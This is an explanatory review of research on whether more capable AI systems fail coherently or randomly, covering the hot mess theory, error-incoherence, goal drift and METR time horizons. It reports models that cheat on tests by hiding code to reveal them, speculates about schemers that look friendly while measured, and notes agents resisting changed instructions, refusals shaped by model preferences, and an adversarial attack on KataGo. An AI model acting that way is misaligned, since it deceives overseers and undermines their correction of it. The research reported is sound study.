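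Preferences can also affect behaviour in ways other than effort. Zhou and Ackerman describe another 2026 study, by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted which charities they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks. Such a model could steer a user's donations towards the causes it ranks highest and still write an equally good grant proposal for the ones it ranks lowest.

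## Are the errors of stronger models more systematic or more random?

Much writing on alignment concerns an AI that directs everything it does toward one goal. A model that writes no better when its writing serves an outcome it prefers doesn't much resemble that AI. In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein argued that more intelligent machines may not resemble it either, because they will fail as people do, by acting in ways that serve no consistent goal. In 2026 he and several colleagues tested this idea on language models by checking whether a model that gets something wrong makes the same error each time.

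### The hot mess theory

Sohl-Dickstein summarized his theory as "getting smarter makes you a hotter mess". His first example was people, who are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet and yet sabotage their own plans and keep changing their goals. Language models seemed similar to him, because their unexpected behaviour almost never comes from pursuing some other clear goal and can change with small details of the prompt or the random seed. He also thought that complex systems are harder to control than simple ones, so it should get harder to make a system pursue only one goal as it becomes more intelligent.

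His evidence was the survey in which volunteers ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Four volunteers wrote the lists, then five people ranked all the entries by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. None of them knew his hypothesis, and each started from a randomly ordered list. Within each category of living creatures, organisations and AI models, the entries ranked as smarter tended to be ranked as less coherent. The volunteers also judged AI models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. He suggested that evolution might explain this gap, since extra intelligence only survives in animals that use it to have more offspring.

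Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study and raised some of the objections himself. People may see coherence in anything they can easily summarise. A crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but look messier only because we understand fewer of its actions.

The lists may also have produced part of the result, because an organisation can become well known by being either clever or well coordinated. Suppose half of all organisations are clever, half are well coordinated, the two qualities are unrelated, and organisations with neither are unknown. Then every well-known organisation that isn't clever is well coordinated, while only half of the clever ones are. Clever organisations would look less coherent on the list even though they are no less coherent in general.

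Even accurate rankings wouldn't be enough to judge how dangerous an incoherent AI is. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that what an agent can achieve is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability grows tenfold while that fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the agent achieves five times as much. One commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* similarly argued that orcas are much better off living next to a nematode worm than next to humans, even if the worm is more coherent.

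Sohl-Dickstein saw one advantage in incoherence, since an incoherent AI would show its faults throughout its development. A very coherent AI with a slightly wrong goal could seem cooperative until that goal conflicted with ours. He added that we should treat it as a warning if intelligence and coherence ever began to rise together.

### How the measure works

Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, replaced the rankings with measurements. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variance (the scatter of its answers) rather than bias (the error of its average answer). A model that competently pursued the wrong goal would make the same mistake every time, so nearly all of its error would be bias, while a hot mess's error would be mostly variance.

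Suppose a developer replaces a small model with a larger one, and their errors split as follows:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Larger model | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

The larger model has a fifth of the smaller model's error, and its answers vary less. But its error-incoherence is three times as high, because bias fell faster than variance. A rise in this measure therefore means that variance makes up a larger share of the remaining error, not that the model has become more erratic.

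The measure is also related to accuracy. Suppose a model answers a question with a single letter each time, and only ever gives the right answer or one particular wrong answer. If it is right a share *p* of the time, then on a squared-error score its bias² is 2(1 − p)² and its variance is 2p(1 − p). Variance is then a share *p* of the total, so the model's error-incoherence on this question equals its accuracy.

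Hägele and colleagues mainly reported a version based on the logarithms of probabilities, but found similar trends with squared errors. In the logarithmic version, the average of many single-letter answers puts almost all its probability on the most common letter. If that letter is the right answer, bias is close to zero and nearly all the remaining error counts as variance.

| Share of answers that are right | Error-incoherence, squared errors | Error-incoherence, logarithms |
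|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

On a question like this, a more accurate model gets a higher incoherence score when the measure uses squared errors. With the logarithmic version, the score rises until the right answer is the most common one and then stays at about 1, however rare the mistakes become. Over a whole test, the score can still fall, because it is the summed variance across all questions divided by the total error. If a better model stops making occasional mistakes on questions it usually gets right, its remaining errors are mostly on questions it always gets wrong, and those errors count as bias.

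### Longer reasoning and more scattered mistakes

Hägele and colleagues tested three commercial reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and the open Qwen3 family at sizes up to 32 billion parameters. They used two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU, and SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes real problems in open-source software. They also asked safety questions, such as how the model feels about being disconnected. On the multiple-choice tests, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and collected three answers per set, 30 in total. They let the commercial models give a probability for every option instead of a single letter, so that the answers could show uncertainty.

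The team sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average or, for coding agents, by the number of actions. Errors became more incoherent as reasoning or action sequences got longer, on every task and in every model. Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected, although the team picked this example because it was among the most variable. When models answered the safety questions in their own words, their answers also varied more on questions that needed longer reasoning, with a few exceptions.

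This could just mean that harder questions take longer and cause more mistakes of every kind. To check, the team compared longer-than-median attempts with shorter ones at the same question. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer attempts were much more incoherent.

The blog post *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for this result. On many questions, a short chain of reasoning can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long chain can support more of them. The answers from longer attempts would then vary more for any model, because of the questions themselves. A model may also reason for longer on attempts where it is already torn between two answers, in which case the indecision would cause the extra length rather than result from it.

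The closest thing to an experiment on length supports these doubts. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer before it answers, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggested that a larger budget gives a model more chances to notice its mistakes and backtrack. An unusually long chain of reasoning is good evidence that a model's answer is unreliable, but there is little evidence that thinking for longer makes its errors more random.

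### What happened as models grew

Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes within each group. Larger models made fewer mistakes in every group. On the easy questions, error-incoherence fell as the models grew. On the hardest questions, bias fell with size about as fast as it did elsewhere, but variance fell much more slowly, so error-incoherence stayed level or rose. The researchers describe this last trend as noisy. They found much the same pattern on GPQA and in Google's Gemma 3 family, but Meta's Llama 3 family didn't show the rise on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

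The measure's dependence on accuracy may explain much of this. On easy questions, a small model is usually right and sometimes slips, so its errors are mostly variance. A larger model slips less, so most of its remaining errors are bias, on questions it reliably gets wrong. On a hard question, the small model may be wrong nearly every time, which counts as bias. The larger model gets some attempts right, so part of that bias becomes variance. The curves can therefore move in opposite directions without any change in the models' goals.

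The team also built a test in which the model's goal was known exactly. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function by moving downhill in steps of fixed length. The networks had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters and learned from 20,000 recorded runs of the program. Each network then made its own runs of 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. Larger networks did better overall, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did, so most of the remaining error was variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

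This result is weaker support for the hot mess theory than it seems, because "variance" has a different meaning here. The networks always wrote the digit to which they assigned the highest probability, without random sampling, so the variance came from their different starting points. The smallest networks also tended to get stuck partway, which kept their variance down, but few people would call that kind of predictability coherence.

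### Averaging away the randomness

Variance is the part of an error that more attempts can remove. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As statistics predicts, variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, while bias stayed the same. For the larger model in the earlier example, with a bias² of 0.02 and a variance of 0.06 for single answers, averaging would have these effects:

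| Answers averaged | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.080 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.16 |

The same model's errors can look random or systematic depending on how its developer uses it. A company that runs a model 16 times and combines the answers will mostly see the mistakes that all 16 runs share. But averaging isn't practical for many actions, such as deleting a database, because an agent can't undo and repeat them.

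### What the critics said, and what changed

RobertM, who wrote *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that a ratio is a poor measure of how much harm a model could do. He asked whether a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 should reassure him that a model won't coherently pursue goals he opposes. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position to be in, because any unintended goal would probably differ between copies of the model and from moment to moment.

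Each of them has a point. The reassurance comes from the low bias, though, since a model with the same bias and no variance would be safer still. The ratio would also be no comfort if bias and variance were both large, because a model could then do a lot of damage in a consistent direction and more at random.

The two also disagreed about what the experiments show. RobertM wrote that in most of them coherence stayed the same or improved with size, and that several of the exceptions looked like noise. Sohl-Dickstein answered that intelligence and error-incoherence rose together in two of the three settings where the team compared them, the survey and the network that walks downhill. The result was mixed in the third, which used actual language models. That makes RobertM's reading more convincing for language models, although both could accept that scale doesn't reliably make errors more systematic.

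RobertM thought the team had assumed away an AI that hides its goals. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, because an AI that secretly aims at the wrong outcome will reach it consistently, so its error will be bias. That is true once the AI acts on its goal, but RobertM pointed out that it could look friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it. A schemer that answers science questions honestly and fixes bugs properly would show no bias on GPQA or SWE-bench. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure bias only where there is an agreed target, and that this limits what they can say about hidden or open-ended goals.

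Another commenter noted that randomness can be the best strategy. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player chooses each move at random with equal probability, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. The player's moves therefore vary as much as possible. A writer who uses a model for new ideas also wants it to give different answers. This variety serves a goal, but a measure that treats one fixed answer as the target would count it as incoherence.

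There was also a dispute about why we should expect incoherence. Hägele and colleagues argue that a language model moves through an enormous space of possible states, and that almost none of the ways it could move amount to optimizing a fixed goal. RobertM replied, quoting Claude, that almost none of them amount to writing grammatical English either, yet training produces models that write it very well. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said his point was that developers have to work hard for every useful property, including the pursuit of a single goal. But RobertM also noted that developers are working very hard on this, because they want systems that can solve difficult problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein answered that they are trying to reduce errors overall, not to change the mix of bias and variance in the errors that remain.

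He also apologised for the blog post that accompanied the paper, parts of which he called sloppy, and the team revised it. Hägele and colleagues now call their measure "error incoherence" and describe its relationship with intelligence as "inconsistent". They present the results as "a piece of evidence" that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the coherent pursuit of goals nobody trained for. In the current paper, they also say that the effect of scale depends on the experiment, but they still predict that advanced AI's failures on complex tasks are likely to be inconsistent.

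That prediction has an important exception when developers reward the wrong thing. In that case, Hägele and colleagues expect bias to dominate as models improve, because a better model gets closer to whatever it was rewarded for. A model that learned a flawed objective perfectly would have no variance. Hägele and colleagues saw no serious flaw of this kind in the targets they tested against, so their results don't show how common such flaws are elsewhere.

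### Evidence from later models

The team chose its models in the summer of 2025, and much more capable ones have come out since. Later studies have mostly measured consistency in other ways, and their results conflict. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, argue that a coherent model can give varied answers because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference among the answers. They wrote 175 short, clear questions that had either high stakes or obviously better and worse answers. They asked a model each question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the answers into groups so that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from two different groups.

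Their score is the entropy of the groups, which is 0 when all 20 answers are compatible. It is about 0.2 if one answer contradicts the other 19, and about 0.56 if the answers split 15 to 5. Recent OpenAI and Anthropic models averaged 0.06, the score of a model that gives one contradictory answer in 20 on about three questions in ten and none on the rest. Depending on the model, between 71% and 94% of the questions produced no contradictions.

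Graham and colleagues also reanalysed the raw data from the hot mess study and found the opposite trend on most conventional measures of consistency, with larger models more consistent. This fits the worked example, where variance fell while its share of the error rose. Graham and colleagues designed their own test to catch only glaring contradictions, so they don't claim to have proved that leading models are coherent. Its short, clear questions also resemble the easy questions on which Hägele and colleagues found that scale helps, so the test provides little evidence about long and difficult tasks.

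The models that did badly had been deliberately trained on narrow, bad examples, such as insecure code. Other researchers use these models as stand-ins for a misaligned AI. When asked 20 times who it was, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities, while ordinary GPT-4.1 gave one. Another version, trained on innocent-looking facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. The two least coherent versions had also lost 16 and 20 points on a test of school mathematics, so some of their contradictions may come from general damage to their abilities. But mixing harmless data into the training of two politically slanted models brought their coherence back to normal. Researchers who study only the narrowly trained versions may therefore conclude that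 misaligned models are incoherent, when the incoherence comes from how these versions were trained.

It is still unclear whether reasoning makes mistakes more random. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports, based on repeated sampling from fixed models, that reasoning makes errors more consistent, the reverse of what the hot mess theory would suggest. However, agreement between answers can be misleading on multiple-choice tests. The paper cites work by Tan and colleagues in which shuffling the options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, so the models had partly been agreeing on a position in the list.

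*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports a different result from a graduate economics exam that 38 models took five times, with and without a misleading passage in the question. The passage made 37 of them less accurate. With the passage, models that reason by default gave the same answer slightly less often from one round to the next, while models that can't reason gave the same answer slightly more often. The effects were small (the consistency score of the reasoning models fell by 0.015). They may not contradict the other finding, because a misleading passage points every attempt towards the same wrong answer, so a model that is misled only some of the time will be less consistent than one that is misled every time.

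A model that gives the same answer every time can still contradict itself. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models on the law of total probability, which connects the chance of an event to its chances under different conditions. Suppose a model puts the chance of a storm at 40%, and the chance of a late flight at 90% with a storm and 20% without one. It should then put the overall chance of a late flight at 48% (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2). If it says 65% when asked directly, that is 17 percentage points higher than its other answers imply.

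The researchers separated conflicts that came and went with the wording of the question from conflicts that persisted. The same model could have very different amounts of each. Gemini's conflicts centered on nonzero values, so asking again would not remove them. Averaging many answers from a model with persistent conflicts would make it look highly consistent across samples but leave its beliefs as incoherent as before. In every model, larger conflicts went with less accurate answers, and direct answers with large conflicts were on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as those with small ones.

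## Do agents trained by reward become more coherent as they improve?

A model's judgements can keep contradicting each other as long as nothing penalises the contradiction. Reinforcement learning penalises some mistakes. An agent acts and receives a number called a reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Developers train game-playing programs this way and, increasingly, language models that work on long tasks. Reinforcement learning is the closest current practice to the strong optimization that Yudkowsky expected to remove any waste people can see.

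### What the reward penalises

Training tries to raise the agent's expected return:

expected return = average of (reward₁ + reward₂ + … + rewardₙ) over everything that could happen

An agent trained to maximise expected total reward is maximising expected utility with total reward as the utility, so if it learns its task perfectly, it satisfies the axioms on that task. Suppose the payoffs in the common-ratio problem are rewards. An agent that takes a certain 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000 earns 200 less on average, and one that takes a 25% chance of 3,000 over a 20% chance of 4,000 earns 50 less. Training therefore pushes the agent towards the 4,000 in both problems, and the human pattern of switching between them disappears. If the developers used the square root of each payoff as the reward, the agent would learn to take the safer option in both, which is also consistent.

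The pressure towards coherence depends on how often a situation comes up. If the high-odds problem appears in one training episode in 10,000, always getting it wrong lowers the average reward by 0.02 per episode, which normal variation during training will hide. If it never appears, getting it wrong doesn't affect reward. Reward also depends only on results, so two of an agent's judgements can contradict each other indefinitely if the actions they lead to do equally well.

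### Bad luck that nobody corrects

An agent usually has to estimate the odds from what happened when it tried each option. Suppose a safe option always pays 1, and a risky one pays 3 or nothing with equal chances, for an average of 1.5. The agent tries each once, then keeps choosing whichever has the higher average payoff so far, and sticks with the risky option if they tie. Half of such agents get nothing on the first risky try, so they return to the safe option and never find out that they were unlucky. The others continue with the risky option, but a bad run soon afterwards can still make them switch. In total, 62% eventually give up on the better option.

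Jerker Denrell and James March analysed this asymmetry in 2001 and called it the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. An agent that overrates an option keeps trying it and corrects its estimate, while an agent that underrates it stops trying it, so its error remains. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that the bias remains even if a bad impression only makes the agent try the option less often. For example, if agents try the risky option three more times after a win but once more after a loss, their estimates average 1.31 instead of the true 1.5.

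These agents look risk-averse, although each one takes whichever option it believes has the higher average payoff. Their choices can satisfy every axiom, because the error is in their beliefs. Developers reduce this error by making agents occasionally try options at random. An agent can do this millions of times in a simulated game, but random choices are expensive for an agent that trades real money. More training should therefore remove this kind of caution sooner in games than elsewhere.

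### The ring that Go programs don't see

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Tony Wang and colleagues, describes a program trained solely to beat it. The program's most effective strategy leads KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo doesn't recognise the danger in time, even when it examines up to 10 million positions before each move. One member of the team learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

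KataGo's mistake counts against Yudkowsky's claim that strongly optimized agents will look coherent to people, because Go players can see it and an enormous amount of training hadn't removed it. The mistake probably persisted because KataGo rarely met such rings when it played against itself, much as the ancestors of Omohundro's bird never lived among shiny bumpers. But it doesn't show that KataGo has inconsistent preferences, since KataGo always plays to win and misjudges one kind of position. An opponent can exploit this misjudgment again and again, as a dealer would exploit circular preferences.

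KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version, which examined about 4,000 positions per move. The lead developer then added positions from newer attacks. A new attacker that used a larger, oblong ring won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even though that version examined about 65,000 positions per move. The extra training helped, since the original attack had succeeded more often, but the latest of these tests still showed the flaw in positions that people find easy to play correctly.

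### Chess positions that should have the same value

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr looked for contradictions in the evaluations of Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine. The engine rates a position from −1 (the player to move will lose) to 1 (the player to move will win). Nobody knows the true value of most positions, so they compared pairs of positions whose values have to match.

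| Change to the position | Why the value should stay the same |
|---|---|
| Play the only legal move | The player had no choice |
| Play the move the engine recommends | The engine had already assumed the best move |
| Mirror the board and swap the sides | Each player takes over the other's situation |
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | The remaining pieces move the same way in every direction |

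The first three checks used 400,000 positions from a database of games, and the last used 200,000 artificial ones. The engine valued some equivalent boards differently, which violates invariance. It did so despite perfect sampling consistency, since it ran without randomness and would give the same board the same value every time.

Training puts little pressure on the engine to correct such a conflict if it picks good moves on both boards. The results cover one engine as it was in 2023 and don't show how often later engines contradict themselves.

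### Accepting and refusing contracts

Language-model agents face choices closer to those in the human experiments when they have to decide whether a task is worth attempting. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut offered models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families contracts to write short Python programs. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1. Each model saw nine contracts in a row, and for each one it estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Half the tasks were ones the models could do and half were ones they couldn't, so a model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average.

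They then worked out a utility function for each model from its decisions. Suppose a model that has broken even so far accepts a contract whenever it puts its chance of success above 75%. At exactly 75% it should be indifferent. If having $0 has a utility of 0 and having $1 has a utility of 1, then

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × u(−$1) = 0

so u(−$1) is −3, and losing a dollar matters three times as much to the model as winning one. The same calculation at other levels of profit fills in the rest of the function.

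In every model, a cutoff of this kind predicted nearly all the decisions, and utility rose with profit. Barkan and colleagues concluded that the models chose approximately as expected utility theory requires, given their own estimates of their chances of success. But those estimates were too high. After repeatedly failing about half of the tasks, all the models still expected to succeed more than half the time. The ones that made money, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, did so mostly by declining more contracts rather than by better judging which tasks they could do. Their caution made up for some of their overconfidence, much as Christiano suggested it does in people.

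The evidence for expected utility is weaker than it sounds. Part of the test couldn't fail, because any cutoff between 0% and 100% produces a utility function that rises with profit. The equation makes each extra dollar worth (1 − cutoff) / cutoff times the one before. A model that accepts everything also fits a cutoff perfectly. The models gave their estimate and decision in the same short reply, which made it easy for them to match. The stakes were always $1 either way, so someone who weights probabilities as prospect theory describes would follow a cutoff too. The experiment shows that the models act on their stated beliefs, but it can't detect Allais's pattern.

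Newer and more capable models didn't consistently do better. They tended to learn more from their failures, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. In an experiment with longer programming tasks, the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and reasoning models judged their chances of success no better than other models did.

### Keeping to an assigned goal

An agent on a long task also has to remember its goal. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike and colleagues asked language models to manage a simulated stock portfolio to either maximize profit or minimize emissions, while messages pushed them towards the other goal. They report that every agent they tested tended to drift from its goal in long runs that required it to adapt under this pressure.

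Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They measured drift as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

An agent with 80% of its budget in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.2. The test was also made harder in several ways.

| Test | Models that reliably followed the goal |
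|---|---|
| 30 rounds under pressure | All except GPT-4o-mini |
| Taking over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had drifted | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini |
| Taking over from GPT-4o-mini after it should have dropped a 32-round temporary goal | GPT-5.1 |
| New instructions that reverse the goal | GPT and Gemini models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning |

Most of the newer models therefore kept to a goal when they worked alone, but many copied a weaker agent's mistakes when shown its record. In the test with a temporary goal, several put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues ran most tests only ten times per model and took the record of drift from a single GPT-4o-mini run. The improvement is clear in the first row, but the other rows show that it depends heavily on the setting.

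The last row also shows that the same behaviour can be both drift and persistence. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing their original goal after the instructions changed. This counts as failure because the experimenters wanted them to switch, but it is also steady pursuit of that goal. Menon and colleagues point out that agents that resist drift may also be harder to correct.

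Later work has found other ways agents lose track of part of their instructions. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) studies agents that finish the task but stop obeying a safety rule from earlier in the conversation. Such an agent would score well on task completion. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), drift builds up from actions that each look reasonable, which makes it hard to catch while the agent is working.

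An agent's worst runs may matter more than its average. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs with a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovers. The meltdowns don't clearly coincide with the model running out of room for its past messages, so more memory may not prevent them.

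The software around a model can also help an agent stick to its plans. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) tested an agent on an interactive game with and without an external record of its commitments. The agent never abandoned its plan when it had the record, but without it, the agent did so almost every time it had a chance to follow the plan. The result comes from one game and only two usable runs without the record, so it is at most a hint that developers could make an agent pursue goals more steadily without making the model itself more coherent.

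### Longer tasks and doubtful measurements

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known evidence that agents can manage increasingly long tasks. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it, and a model's 50% time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in late 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

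METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argues that agents often struggle more with combining many actions than with any single step. Time horizons are therefore relevant to whether agents can sustain pursuit of a goal. If any mistake ruined the task, an agent would have to get each step right 99.3% of the time to finish a 100-step task half the time, and 99.93% of the time for a 1,000-step task. Agents can repair some mistakes, so the accuracy they need is lower.

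But a time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as the time an agent can work alone, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. A model's horizon can also grow because the model knows more. Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If it had failed by losing its way at random, it would have succeeded some of the time on most of them, so skill probably explains much of the difference between tasks.

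The newest figures are also the least reliable.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | The 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | Only 5 of 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 to over 270 hours | The result depends on how METR counts cheating |

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says the interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because models can now do nearly all the tasks in the test. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. It also often has to estimate how long the long tasks take people. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long ones.

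GPT-5.6 Sol's result is also doubtful because the model cheated. METR (2026) found in its June evaluation that it did so more often than any other public model tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives the resulting range as 11.3 to over 270 hours, but METR considers none of these figures reliable. An agent that cheats this persistently may be very good at pursuing a high score instead of the intended goal. In this case, Hägele and colleagues expect a model's errors to become more systematic as it improves.

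In November METR published new measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that models remain weaker where success depends on judgement. METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so we would expect roughly this difference if agents mostly improve at what their training rewards.

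OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from November, estimates that the company's agents' success on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve a model to users. Critics such as Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argue that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than METR's chart would suggest. That is an objection to extrapolating the chart, but OpenAI's figures still rose. In several incidents in 2026, agents kept up unauthorized activity over long periods, which is evidence that they can sustain a course of action but not that they choose consistently.

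### Which kind of coherence improves?

Agents have improved most clearly at sticking to a goal. Newer agents complete longer tasks and resist pressure that made older agents change goals, at least where success is easy to check and the record of past actions doesn't mislead them. An unknown share of this improvement comes from greater skill and better supporting software.

The evidence on sampling consistency is mixed. Reward training can make an agent succeed more reliably, but METR's results for GPT-5 and the Vending-Bench breakdowns show that success still varies from run to run. An agent can also make the same mistake every time, as the chess engine did.

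Little research has tested whether reward training brings an agent's choices closer to the axioms outside its training tasks. The contract experiment couldn't detect violations of independence, and the Go and chess results concern mistaken or conflicting beliefs. The nearest evidence is that models trained in mathematics choose more like a risk-neutral benchmark on simple gambles, but risk neutrality is a different standard from the axioms. A direct test would give one model increasing amounts of reward training on tasks that penalize failure. At each stage, researchers would ask it both halves of Allais-type problems and the same problem in two wordings, keeping all these questions out of its training.
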